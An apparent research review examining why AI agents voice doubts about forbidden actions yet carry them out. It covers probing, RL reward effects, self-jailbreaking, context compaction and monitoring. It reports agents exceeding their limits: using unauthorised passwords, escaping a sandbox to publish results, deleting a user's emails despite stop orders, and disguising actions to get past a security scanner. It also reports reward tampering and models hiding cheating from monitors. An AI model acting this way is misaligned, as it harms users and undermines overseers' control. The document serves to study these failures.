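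A probe can also detect information that the model is not yet using to choose an answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) studied calculations with carried digits. Probes read the carries from the model's activations more accurately at the prompt than during the reasoning. But when the researchers asked for the answer directly at successive points in the reasoning, it usually became correct and stayed correct only near the end.

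The probe may instead have detected the next few words the model will write. An agent might write, "I could log in with this password, but nobody authorised it." Just before "log in", the activations must contain whatever the model needs to write those words, so a probe could indicate a decision to log in when the model is only about to mention it.

Han and colleagues trained two probes at the same position, just before a model mentioned one of the wrong answers to a reasoning puzzle. One probe predicted the answer the model was about to mention, and the other predicted its final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time and the second only 22.1%, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. When the researchers replaced the activations before one mention with those from before another, the model's next mention changed to match in 70% of cases. Its final answer changed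 in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the replacement.

They also found a case where the explanation fails. When Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions with reasoning switched on, a probe that drew on the whole trace so far predicted the final answer much better than it predicted the next option to appear in the trace. It predicted the final answer well even before any option had appeared. On 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer about 80% of the time and the correct answer only 12% of the time, so it was picking up the answer the model would give and not just the correct one.

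The two experiments used different models, tasks and probes, and an attempt at a matched comparison failed because some of the probes did not train properly. Anyone who claims that an agent decided before writing its doubt should still run a simple control, which is to check that the same activations don't predict the agent's next words equally well.

Even a genuine early signal may have no influence on what a model does. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that probes could predict from the first step of a trace whether its answer would be wrong, with an AUROC of 0.79, before any error appeared in the text. Four attempts to use the signal to correct the answer failed. In the grid world, steering towards a chosen move succeeded in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push. These failures do not prove that the signals had no influence. One of the attempts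 to correct errors left the model unable to write coherently, so it was a poor test. But without a successful intervention, the evidence shows only that early signals predict the outcome.

### An inclination to refuse that disappears

A doubt could also be ineffective for reasons other than an early preference for acting. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on examples of refusals and ordinary answers. They used its output to track how strongly several open models were inclined to refuse harmful requests as they reasoned about them.

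In models with weak safety training, the score rose during the reasoning to roughly the same level as in well-behaved models and stayed there. It then dropped sharply in the last few tokens, where the reasoning ends and the answer begins, and the models complied. Models that reliably refused showed little or no drop.

The score may not measure an inclination to refuse as directly as its name suggests. The refusals in the training data were responses to harmful requests, while the ordinary answers came from everyday conversations, so the two groups also differed in topic. A probe could have learned to detect dangerous topics, in which case it would give a high score throughout any reasoning about them, whether or not the model was inclined to refuse.

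The intervention is more convincing. Yin and colleagues found that a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, pushed against refusal at the final step. Switching off about 3% of the heads cut the models' compliance with harmful requests to below 10%. Something at that step was evidently helping to suppress refusals the models could otherwise make.

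The models in this study were answering single requests, and nobody seems to have shown the same drop just before an agent's tool call. If it happens there, an agent could write a sincere-looking objection, show internal signs of holding back, and still act.

### Telling the processes apart

A researcher could interrupt the clinic agent before the reasoning, just before the doubt, just after it and at the end, and each time make it choose immediately whether to log in. If the agent had decided before it began reasoning, it would choose to log in about equally often at every point. If other reasons had outweighed the doubt, the rate would start lower, perhaps fall at the doubt, and then climb as the agent found reasons to continue.

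Letting the agent reason normally from each point measures how often it ends up logging in, not whether it had already decided to. If it logs in 95% of the time when re-run from the prompt, it may have decided already, or its reasoning may reliably lead there. Similarly, a model that gets 102 every time it works out 17 × 6 doesn't necessarily have the answer before it does the calculation. The forced choice is needed to separate these two explanations.

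If some runs of the same prompt end in a login and others do not, the activations before the reasoning cannot have fixed the outcome, because they are the same in every run apart from small numerical differences. The difference must have come from what the model wrote or from the results it received. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) selected harmful requests for which the outcome varied between reasoning traces but hardly varied once a trace was complete. It then re-ran the models ten times from the end of each sentence to find where in the trace the outcome was settled.

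When Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5 from just before it committed to the upload, fewer than half of the runs went on to act outside the sandbox, so its actions were not completely fixed at that point. However, another model was supplying the results of its commands, and some of the variation may have come from that model.

Forced choices would be a poor test for a late loss, because they make the model go through the final step early. Yin and colleagues found that cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more common, so a late loss could look like an outweighed doubt. A better test would combine a refusal probe, trained on examples matched for topic, with an intervention limited to the last few tokens. In a late loss, the probe's score would stay high after the doubt and fall only at the end, and the intervention would stop the agent from acting.

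### What counts as "before" in a long run

Most of these experiments involve a single answer or choice. The grid-world agent makes a series of moves, but at each one it sees only the current grid and whether it has the key, not its earlier moves or reasoning. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) comes closer to an agent's ordinary work. It recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-70B in 988 runs in which the model searched for information to answer questions, with all its earlier steps included in the prompt. But the runs were limited to 25 steps, while Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions.

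By the time an agent reasons about one action in a run of that length, it has already reasoned about its plan. At step 900, its prompt contains its earlier decisions or a summary of them. A probe applied just before the agent reasons about its next action might predict that action very well because the agent wrote down its plan a hundred steps earlier. The decision would then predate the latest doubt, but it could still have come from written reasoning.

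The order of events in the Mythos 5 run fits this description. When the model wrote that publishing its package on the real PyPI would be wrong, it had already started to carry out that plan.

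## What does training teach an agent to do with its objections?

What a model does after writing an objection depends on how it has learned to continue from such sentences. Agents learn much of this through outcome-based reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program scores only the final result of each attempt, not the reasoning behind it. This training could plausibly teach a model to object and then carry on, because the scoring never requires it to act on its objections, but the evidence that it does so is mixed.

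### How a reward affects a doubt

Suppose a developer turns the clinic's failing backup into a training task. At the end of each attempt, the scorer runs the backup and gives 1 if it works and 0 if it does not. It does not check which passwords the agent used. The model makes eight attempts, with these invented results:

| What the agent does | Attempts | Backup works? | Reward | Reward minus average |
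|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the other team's password without comment | 2 | Yes | 1 | +0.5 |
| Doubts that it may use the password, then uses it | 2 | Yes | 1 | +0.5 |
| Doubts that it may use the password, then uses it | 1 | No | 0 | −0.5 |
| Doubts that it may use the password, stops and tells the user | 2 | No | 0 | −0.5 |
| Tries only permitted methods, fails and says so | 1 | No | 0 | −0.5 |

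A common training method, GRPO, compares attempts at the same task. In simplified form, it gives attempt *i* an advantage

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *r̄*,

where *r*ᵢ is the attempt's reward and *r̄* is the average for the group. Training then makes every token the model wrote in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

In this example, training makes the agent more likely to follow the sentence "Nobody mentioned this password" with a login and less likely to follow it with a message to the user. The agent that stopped for a good reason gets the same score as the one that used the password and failed.

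Training also makes the doubt slightly less likely, because it appears in two successful attempts and three unsuccessful ones. Let *p* be the chance that the model goes ahead after writing a doubt, and *s* the chance that going ahead works. If the model always goes ahead when it has no doubt, writing the doubt lowers its expected reward by (1 − *p*)*s*. The model can avoid this loss by no longer writing the doubt, or by writing it and going ahead anyway. Once *p* reaches 1, the doubt no longer lowers the expected reward, so training stops discouraging it.

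Some doubts help the agent earn its reward. If clearing a folder would break the backup, an agent that worries it might and checks first will score better. Outcome-based training could therefore teach a model to act on doubts about whether a plan will work and ignore doubts about whether it is allowed. The Hugging Face agent that deleted its own script to protect its result behaved this way.

### Tasks that cannot be done within their limits

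Suppose instead that nobody can fix the backup without the other team's password. Every attempt that stays within scope now earns 0. If all eight do, each has an advantage of 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. If one agent uses the password and succeeds, its advantage is +7/8 and the others get −1/8 each. As long as the scorer accepts the result, the model can learn only to cross the boundary from a task that is impossible within scope. Many of the tasks in the Hugging Face case were impossible within scope, but that was a test, not training.

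Anthropic's *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* describes an experiment to find out what such rewards can do. The company deliberately trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of its own training environments where it knew models could cheat. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, a model trained this way attacked in 38% of runs (margin of error about 26% to 52%), while eight other Claude models never attacked.

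This is good evidence that rewarding a model for cheating can make it willing to break rules elsewhere to complete a task. But the attack rate does not show whether the model objected before it attacked. Ordinary training should also contain far fewer environments that reward cheating.

### Why developers avoid grading the reasoning

To correct this, the scorer could read the trace and deduct points whenever the model writes "nobody authorised this" and continues. The model could avoid the deduction by stopping, but it could also leave out the sentence and still collect the reward for a working backup. According to *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026), Baker and colleagues showed in 2025 that basing part of the reward on a monitor of the model's reasoning can lead the model to hide its cheating instead of giving it up. Rewarding objections that end in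 stopping has a similar weakness, since the model could object to steps it never intended to take.

During some of the training for its recent models, OpenAI accidentally graded their reasoning, because the language models that helped set the reward also saw it. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the evidence that this did not make the trained models harder to monitor, and mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

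A trace can become less informative even when training does not grade it. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* also cites work from 2026 in which supervising only the output led models to obscure their reasoning, an effect that carried over to other tasks. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), monitors were poor at detecting cheating in models trained with a faulty reward, with a best score of 0.34, where 1 is perfect. On coding questions, some traces shrank to short phrases that gave a monitor little information.

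Outcome-based training rewards the action, and developers have good reason not to reward the reasoning, but neither practice directly trains an agent to stop when it objects. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about reasoning in general, that rewarding final answers is not enough to make them depend on the written steps. During reinforcement learning, the steps became clearer and the answers depended on them more if the model had first been trained to imitate examples, a stage called supervised learning.

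### Correct reasoning followed by another action

The gap between reasoning and action also appears in tasks with no rule to break. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma2 27B play a game in which each button pays out a random amount around its own fixed average, and the player has 50 presses to earn as much as possible. They told the model to follow a standard strategy of scoring every button and always pressing the one with the highest score. The score is the button's average payout so far plus a bonus, which is larger the less often the player has pressed the button and infinite for an untried button.

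The model correctly calculated which button was right in 87% of its responses. It pressed that button in only 21% of those responses, and in 58% it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (the paper's introduction puts this at 64%).

In a published example, the model calculated that the untried buttons had infinite scores and wrote that it would explore them later. It then named green, which it had already pressed seven times, as the button with the highest score. Its closing explanation acknowledged that the untried buttons had high priority, but said green's score was "high enough to warrant another try". Pressing green followed from the trace's conclusion, but that conclusion contradicted the earlier calculation. An agent that describes a server as out of scope and then writes that it should continue contradicts itself in much the same way.

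Schmied and colleagues then trained two smaller versions of the model, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, using the game's payouts as rewards. Both played better, and the smaller one tried 12% more of the buttons. When the researchers added a reward of 1 each time the model tried a new button, the share of buttons it tried rose from 50% to 70%. They claim in the abstract that training narrowed the gap between knowing and doing. But they measured that gap only in the 27-billion-parameter model, which they didn't train, so their evidence for the claim is that the smaller models played better.

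A model gets more reward in this game when it acts on correct reasoning, but less reward in the clinic task when it acts on a correct objection. The same kind of training on the clinic task could therefore make a model less likely to act on its objections. The 27-billion-parameter model also had a large gap between its reasoning and its actions without any training on the game, which suggests that a model can ignore its own reasoning without being rewarded for doing so.

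### Models that reason themselves into compliance

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found something closer to an overridden objection. They tested 313 plainly harmful requests on open models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters that developers had trained further to reason about subjects such as maths and code. Before this training, the models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of the requests. Afterwards, they did so for 60% to 95%.

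In about 20% to 60% of the unsafe responses, the trace contained what Yong and Bach call self-jailbreaking, in which the model supplies an innocent reason for the request that the user never gave, for example that the user is a security professional or that the question is hypothetical. In more than 85% of these cases the model had also written that the request was harmful or illegal. When the researchers asked directly whether the requests were safe, the models correctly called 95% to 99% of them unsafe.

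To test the effect of these invented reasons, Yong and Bach had one model, s1.1-7B, rewrite such sentences until they no longer excused the request, while keeping all the earlier reasoning. They then used the model's activations to calculate scores for compliance and perceived harmfulness. The original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9, whereas the rewritten ones changed them by only −0.2 and 0.1. But even before it started reasoning, s1.1-7B was already much more inclined to comply than the model it was built from, so the invented reasons were probably only part of the cause of the unsafe answers.

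These results suggest that rewards don't explain everything. Some of the models had been through reinforcement learning, but others had only imitated examples of reasoning. s1.1-7B learned from just 1,000 such examples, and Yong and Bach did not find frequent excuses such as "maybe the user" in them. The model still learned to talk itself out of objections, even though its reasoning training never rewarded it for doing so.

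Adding as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training data raised the refusal rate above 95%, but about 37% of the safe responses still included self-jailbreaking. The model still wrote excuses but acted on them much less often, so training can change what a model does after writing an excuse even if it keeps writing them. These results come from single requests to fairly small models, and an agent that raises an objection midway through a task has more reasons to continue than a model answering a single request.

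### Anthropic's search for a cause

Anthropic looked for what caused the biased reasoning it had diagnosed in Mythos 5, and found no single cause. It first built 12 scenarios that tend to elicit such reasoning and ran each one five times per model. Another model scored the results from 1 to 10 (worst). Most of the older models averaged between 4.5 and 5.9, and Mythos 5 averaged about 4. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged less than 2.

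Mythos 5 scored better on biased reasoning than most of its predecessors, yet surprisingly it took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs in the simulations of its hacking exercise. Opus 4.6, which had one of the worst scores for biased reasoning, took such actions in 21%. A model's tendency to argue its way past constraints evidently does not determine how much harm it does.

Anthropic then searched its training records for episodes in which a model recognised a constraint, argued its way to a convenient conclusion and broke the constraint. This closely resembles stating a doubt and then acting anyway. For Mythos 5, the share of such episodes was 3.4% early in reinforcement learning, 1.7% in the middle and 2.0% late. The share also fell for Mythos Preview, and it stayed between 2.4% and 2.9% for three other models.

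In 42% of Mythos 5's flagged episodes, the largest group, the model argued that the tests would not check for the violation, as one would expect from a model that has learned to aim for a high score. But in 19% of the episodes the model made up an excuse for giving up, so biased reasoning can also lead a model to stop. Claims that the environment was not real, which played a large part in the PyPI incident, accounted for 0.5%.

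A separate scan looked for reckless or dishonest acts that a model excused by calling the environment simulated. It found them in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, mostly in computer-use tasks. In some of these tasks, flaws made the intended solution unavailable, as in the impossible version of the clinic task. In one episode, the model noted that paying for a ticket with a colleague's card might be financial misuse, but paid anyway because it believed, correctly, that it was in a sandbox. Within these groups of tasks, the rate of such acts fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late in training.

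If rewards were teaching Mythos 5 to override its objections, one would expect these rates to rise, and they did not. Anthropic takes this to suggest that its environments do not directly encourage biased reasoning. That is a reasonable inference, but the rate combines two quantities:

P(doubt and act) = P(doubt) × P(act | doubt).

Suppose a model states doubts in 10% of episodes early in training and acts anyway in 30% of those. Later, it states doubts in 4% of episodes and acts anyway in 50% of those. The share of episodes in which it states a doubt and still acts falls from 3% to 2%, even though each doubt has become less likely to stop it. The argument from rewards is about how often the model acts once it has stated a doubt, but Anthropic reports only the combined rate. That rate could also fall because the model had begun to cross boundaries without writing anything about them.

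*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) did find a rise. It trained models by reinforcement learning to prefer certain choices, then gave them written principles that required the opposite. According to a model that judged the traces, reasoning slanted towards the trained choice increased steadily over training. This happened whether the training favoured safe or risky options, so the conflict between a trained preference and a rule may matter more than what the rule protects. The results could differ from Anthropic's because the experiment created that conflict deliberately, whereas Anthropic's production training mixes many tasks, most of which presumably reward the model without requiring it to break a rule.

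### Rewarding an agent for stopping

A developer can reward an agent for stopping without grading its reasoning. Anthropic does this in some of its "alignment environments". It takes an ordinary task, adds a legitimate obstacle that makes the task impossible, and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. In the clinic example, stopping would now earn 1 and using the password would earn 0.

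To measure the effect, Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning, which averaged about 5.2 for biased reasoning, and trained it further with more alignment environments. The average fell to 2.8. The released Mythos 5, trained from the same version without the additional environments, averaged 4.1.

The model's reasoning became less biased when it was rewarded for stopping, which fits the argument from rewards. But the released model, trained without the additional environments, also improved, by 1.1 points compared with 2.4. More reinforcement learning reduced the bias in both cases, the opposite of what the simple argument predicts. Rewards for stopping might also reduce biased reasoning whatever its cause, just as the 50 safety examples restored refusals in a model that had never been rewarded for complying.

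Rewards can produce an agent that breaks rules to finish a task, as the model trained on 80 faulty environments shows. A model can also learn to argue past its own objections through imitation, as s1.1-7B did. Whether rewards taught Mythos 5 to argue past its objections remains an open question.

Several studies from 2026 train models to stop, but mostly by declining to answer a question. *TIAR* (2026) analyses a scheme that gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the model has probability *p* of being right, answering earns 2*p* − 1 on average, so the model should abstain when *p* is below one half. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) instead gives a fixed positive reward for stopping, which developers can adjust to make the model stop more or less often.

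In practice, training can teach a model to abstain without teaching it when to. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a model on school maths problems with a penalty for wrong answers and neither reward nor penalty for "I don't know". With penalties below a certain threshold, the model abstained on 1% to 3% of new problems, about as often as before training. At four times the threshold, it abstained on at least 99%, including problems it had previously solved in all eight attempts.

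These schemes also address the wrong kind of doubt. They make a model stop when it is likely to fail, whereas the clinic agent is likely to succeed if it uses the password. A penalty for failure would even favour the password over a permitted method that might not work. To discourage the login, the scorer has to detect it. Suppose that it does so with probability *q* and then gives −*c* instead of 1, while stopping earns 0. Using the password still pays on average if

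(1 − *q*) − *qc* > 0, or *q* < 1/(1 + *c*).

Stopping is the better choice only if the scorer catches more than half of the logins when the penalty is 1, or more than a quarter when the penalty is 3.

*AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, is closer to the clinic case because it includes legitimate tasks that become impossible or harmful partway through. It also notes that other tests of tool use rarely reward stopping. But it only measures whether agents stop and does not train them to. None of these studies rewards a model for reporting a problem to a person, something the agents in the Hugging Face attack failed to do.

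Developers also have commercial reasons to be wary of training an agent to stop. While training Mythos 5, Anthropic had weak evidence that early versions of a few alignment environments made the model lazier. It trained one version with them and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now calls leaving out the environments a mistake and no longer believes they were particularly responsible for the laziness. It also penalised the released version for unnecessary clarifying questions during training, and asking the user is the most direct way for an agent to settle a doubt about permission. Because Anthropic made both changes at once, comparing the two versions cannot show how much each contributed to the differences between them.

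## Why do long runs without a person present weaken a doubt?

Even an agent that acts on nearly all its doubts can fail if a run gives it enough chances. Suppose an agent with no doubts takes a forbidden action 20% of the time when one is available, and a doubt cuts this to 2%. On any single decision the doubt works well, since it prevents nine in ten of these actions. But if a run contains 100 such decisions and each is independent of the others, the chance of at least one forbidden action is

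1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

The cumulative chance passes 50% at the 35th decision. To keep it at 5% for the whole run, the doubt would have to reduce the chance at each decision to about one in 2,000.

During a long run, an agent's doubt has to stop it every time it considers an irreversible action, because a single lapse can't be undone. If the agent moves another team's folder at step 40 and has second thoughts at step 60, it can move the folder back. If it deleted the only copy, it can't restore the folder, even if it held back on 99 other occasions.

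A run of 100 steps will usually contain far fewer than 100 such decisions, because most steps, such as reading a file, involve no forbidden option. The decisions are also not independent, since each one becomes part of the prompt for the next.

### When one decision affects the next

A run can be much safer than the calculation implies if the agent's decisions depend on each other, as when it settles a question correctly at the start and sticks to its answer. Suppose that in nine runs out of ten the agent reads its instructions as a firm prohibition and never breaks it, and in the tenth it takes the forbidden action at 20% of its opportunities. The average chance at each decision is still 2%, but only about 10% of runs of 100 decisions include a forbidden action, rather than the 87% expected if the decisions were independent.

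It can also make a run more dangerous. If the doubt disappears for only the last ten of the 100 decisions, and the chance returns to 20% for each of them, the total chance rises from 87% to 98%. A wrong answer can persist just as a right one can, as when Mythos 5 decided that the internet was simulated and never seriously reconsidered.

Studies of goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from the goal it was given, have found both kinds of persistence. *Technical Report* (2025) had agents trade stocks in a simulation while messages pressed them to pursue a different goal. All the agents drifted to some degree, and the study found evidence that they became more likely to copy patterns in the preceding text as it grew longer.

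*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. The researchers instructed the agent to maximise profit and sent it messages pressing it to reduce emissions instead. They scored drift from 0 (all the money was in stocks that served the assigned goal) to 1 (none was). Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at about 0.

The newer models then received the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and continued it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically identified the correct goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently kept to the goal.

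A model's own history can have the same effect. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers changed its standing instructions to favour low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to adopt the new goal, although Sonnet was much better at switching when it could reason first.

These results are better evidence about what follows a first lapse than about how likely a first lapse is. The newer models hardly drifted until the researchers gave them a transcript full of drift, and that transcript came from a single run. Menon and colleagues also tried a simulated emergency room and found that the effect depended heavily on the setting. Still, once an agent has overridden one doubt, its prompt contains a record of it doing so, and some models evidently continue the pattern instead of correcting it.

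### How instructions and doubts drop out of the context

In compaction, a harness shortens a context that is approaching the model's limit. Some harnesses cut old material, such as the results of earlier commands. Most have a model write a summary, which then replaces the history. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), Codex shows users a warning that repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

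Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured what happens to rules when an agent's context is summarized. In one of their benchmarks, an agent has to rebuild a program that it can run but whose source code it cannot see. The task prompt forbids copying the original, using the internet, and submitting work derived from the original. These rules appear only in the first message, so they remain in the agent's context only if each summary repeats them.

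The first summary dropped an average of 0.92 of the three rules. The average rose to 1.93 by the tenth summary and 2.65 by the thirtieth. A rule missing from one summary is unlikely to return in the next, because the model writes each new summary from the last. Models differed widely, with GPT-5.3-Codex dropping 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 dropping 0.51. Part of the rise over a run may come from the mix of models, since the late summaries came from the runs that compacted most often.

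Salle and colleagues took 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction in 44 real coding sessions and checked whether the next summary included them. The summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 36.8% of the instructions about what not to do or touch. Requirements are clearly useful in a summary written to help the agent continue. Salle and colleagues suggest that the agent doesn't need the prohibitions to continue, "only to continue correctly". The agent can also reread its own files to find out what it was building, but a prohibition may exist only in the lost conversation.

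The agents in the benchmark began to cheat before the first compaction, so losing the rules does not explain when they started. The cheating may even have contributed to the loss, if an agent that is already breaking a rule is less likely to repeat it in a summary.

These figures don't cover doubts. An agent's doubt is probably easier to lose than a user's instruction, because it appears in the reasoning trace, which some harnesses discard. One method Salle and colleagues tested deletes all earlier reasoning before the model writes the summary. *RECAP* (2026) describes a design that keeps the original task prompt alongside the summary, so a rule in that prompt survives. But if the agent first suspects at step 400 that a server belongs to somebody else, the suspicion survives only if the summary or the last retained step mentions it.

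An instruction can also lose its influence while it is still in the context. *Governance Decay* (2026) cites work by Gamage in which instructions not to do something became less effective as a conversation grew.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs on the user's own computer, trashed or archived hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. In posts quoted by Willison (2026), Yue writes that she had told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". When she saw from her phone that it was deleting emails, she sent several messages, including "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW". It carried on until she ran to the computer and shut it down.

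Yue said that her real inbox, unlike the small one she had used for testing, was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the resulting summary left out her instruction. Her explanation is plausible. VelvetShark's *OpenClaw Memory Masterclass*, a guide by one of the program's maintainers, accepts it and explains that OpenClaw reloads rules saved in certain files but doesn't protect instructions given in chat. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* adds that the agent was already archiving old email from other accounts when she gave the instruction. If a summary kept that job but dropped the instruction to wait, deleting old messages would have looked like part of the same job.

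However, TechCrunch could not independently verify what happened, according to its report in Powered by AI's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* (2026). Yue said in a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that she had deleted all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed one.

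Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that Yue asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered being told not to act without approval, and it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question had just restated the rule, so the answer does not necessarily contradict her own account. Like the PocketOS agent's confession, it shows only that the model could recognise a violation once somebody described it.

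A summary may have left out the original instruction, but that doesn't explain why the agent kept going after several new messages told it to stop. Those messages may not have reached the model while it was in the middle of a turn, or the model may have read them and continued. The published screenshots don't show which happened.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether compaction could cause this kind of failure. They gave the open model gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told to. The harness compacted the context at 100,000 tokens, after which a scripted user wrote "Keep going" or something similar but never approved a deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

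The instruction was missing from the summary in 75 of the sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). In the 25 sessions where the summary included the instruction, the agent deleted emails in two (8%). These rates are rough, because the 100 sessions continued from only 20 summaries, each used with five different wordings of "Keep going". The results support Yue's explanation as a possibility, but they don't show that it is what happened to her.

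Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, but this did not fully solve the problem, and the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. One reason may be that a summary can change the task as well as omit a rule. In a published example, the agent's job had been to suggest deletions, but the summary described it as deleting promotional and spam emails, which contradicted the repeated instruction.

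Wang and colleagues also tested other summarising methods on long transcripts into which they had inserted a user's constraint. On average, only 17% of the constraints survived. On one set of agent transcripts, the best open model kept about 90% of constraints when the text was 10,000 tokens long, but only 36% at 100,000. A separate small model that listed constraints as the user stated them kept more than 90%. This model would have helped Yue, but it reads only the user's messages, so it would not record the agent's own doubts.

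In cases like Yue's, the agent may never have had a doubt to override. Doubt about whether an action is permitted depends on knowing what the user allowed, and an agent that no longer has the user's instruction has no reason to hesitate before breaking it.

### When nobody can answer

In a conversation, an agent that doubts whether it may do something can ask. Suppose the clinic agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the owner of the password would let it log in. If it asks, it can do the right thing after a short wait, whatever the answer is. If nobody is there, its doubt is just as well founded, but it can no longer ask, which was the best response. It can either log in and be wrong 30% of the time, or stop and fail unnecessarily 70% of the time.

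The agent then has to choose between the two remaining options, logging in or stopping, usually with the task as its only stated goal. Its prompt describes a working backup but probably not when an unfinished one would be acceptable. By the only standard the agent has been given, logging in counts as progress and stopping counts as failure. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack reached this point when they considered reporting a problem and found no user to report it to.

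The harness may not let the agent stop, either. In some of Salle and colleagues' benchmark runs, the harness automatically answered messages without a tool call instead of returning control to a person. The reply told the agent to take the next step and that it had plenty of time left. This is a sensible way to keep an agent from giving up on a research task too early, but an agent that stopped to ask "Am I allowed to use this?" would have received the same reply.

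In one session of the inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction instead of answering the agent's question, and the agent wrote a statement resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another failure, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time, eventually deleting eight emails. These cases show that an agent can ask for approval without waiting for anyone to give it, but they are individual examples from one open model, so they don't show how common the behaviour is.

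### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the staff's early use of an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction in their environment. The new model often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox.

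In one case, OpenAI had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions. The sandbox blocked external access, so the model spent an hour looking for a weakness in it, found one and published the result.

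A user could have settled the conflict between the two sets of instructions in a sentence. OpenAI does not report whether the model wrote down any doubt about the conflict. Earlier models also tried to submit their results, but gave up when they found no way out of the sandbox. They stopped at least partly because they lacked persistence or skill, not because they respected the instruction. An agent that gives up early makes fewer decisions at which a doubt could fail to stop it. A more persistent model loses that protection, even if it is no more willing to break a rule at any one step.

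The submission also shows that an action can be irreversible without looking destructive. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries cited it.

In a second case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. After a security scanner blocked its first attempt, the model disguised what it was doing to get past the scanner. It was open about this in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. OpenAI notes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the overall result. A model that doubts only a single step may therefore miss the problem.

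OpenAI paused access to the model after these incidents. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and says that training the new model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it for the user to inspect. Because OpenAI made several changes together and published no rates, we can't tell from its post how much better memory helped. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored limited access. That is encouraging, but several weeks is a short record for a failure that may take only one bad decision in a very long run.

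## What can a monitor learn from the trace, and can it act in time?

A live monitor, like the one OpenAI added for its long-running model, can intervene during a run, while an offline monitor reads the transcript afterwards, sometimes months later. Both can detect whether the agent wrote a doubt and whether it acted, but each combination supports only some conclusions.

| Doubt in the trace? | Action taken? | What this shows | What it does not show |
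|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The consideration was in the text the agent was working from, and nothing stopped the action | That the agent intended harm, that it still held the doubt when it acted, or that the doubt had no effect on the odds |
| Yes | No | The agent raised the consideration and held back in this run | That the doubt made it hold back, or that it would hold back again |
| No | Yes | The agent acted without writing an objection | That the model represented no objection |
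| No | No | The agent did nothing forbidden in this run | That it noticed an opportunity, or would decline one |

When an agent writes a doubt and then acts, the trace shows that the problem came up, but the doubt alone doesn't show what the agent concluded about it. The Hugging Face agent that called its exploit out of scope still held that objection when it continued, whereas Mythos 5 had persuaded itself to drop an objection. Neither trace contains a stated wish to hurt anyone. To show intent, an investigator would need evidence that the agent wanted the harm, or expected and accepted it, and a remark about scope is weak evidence of either.

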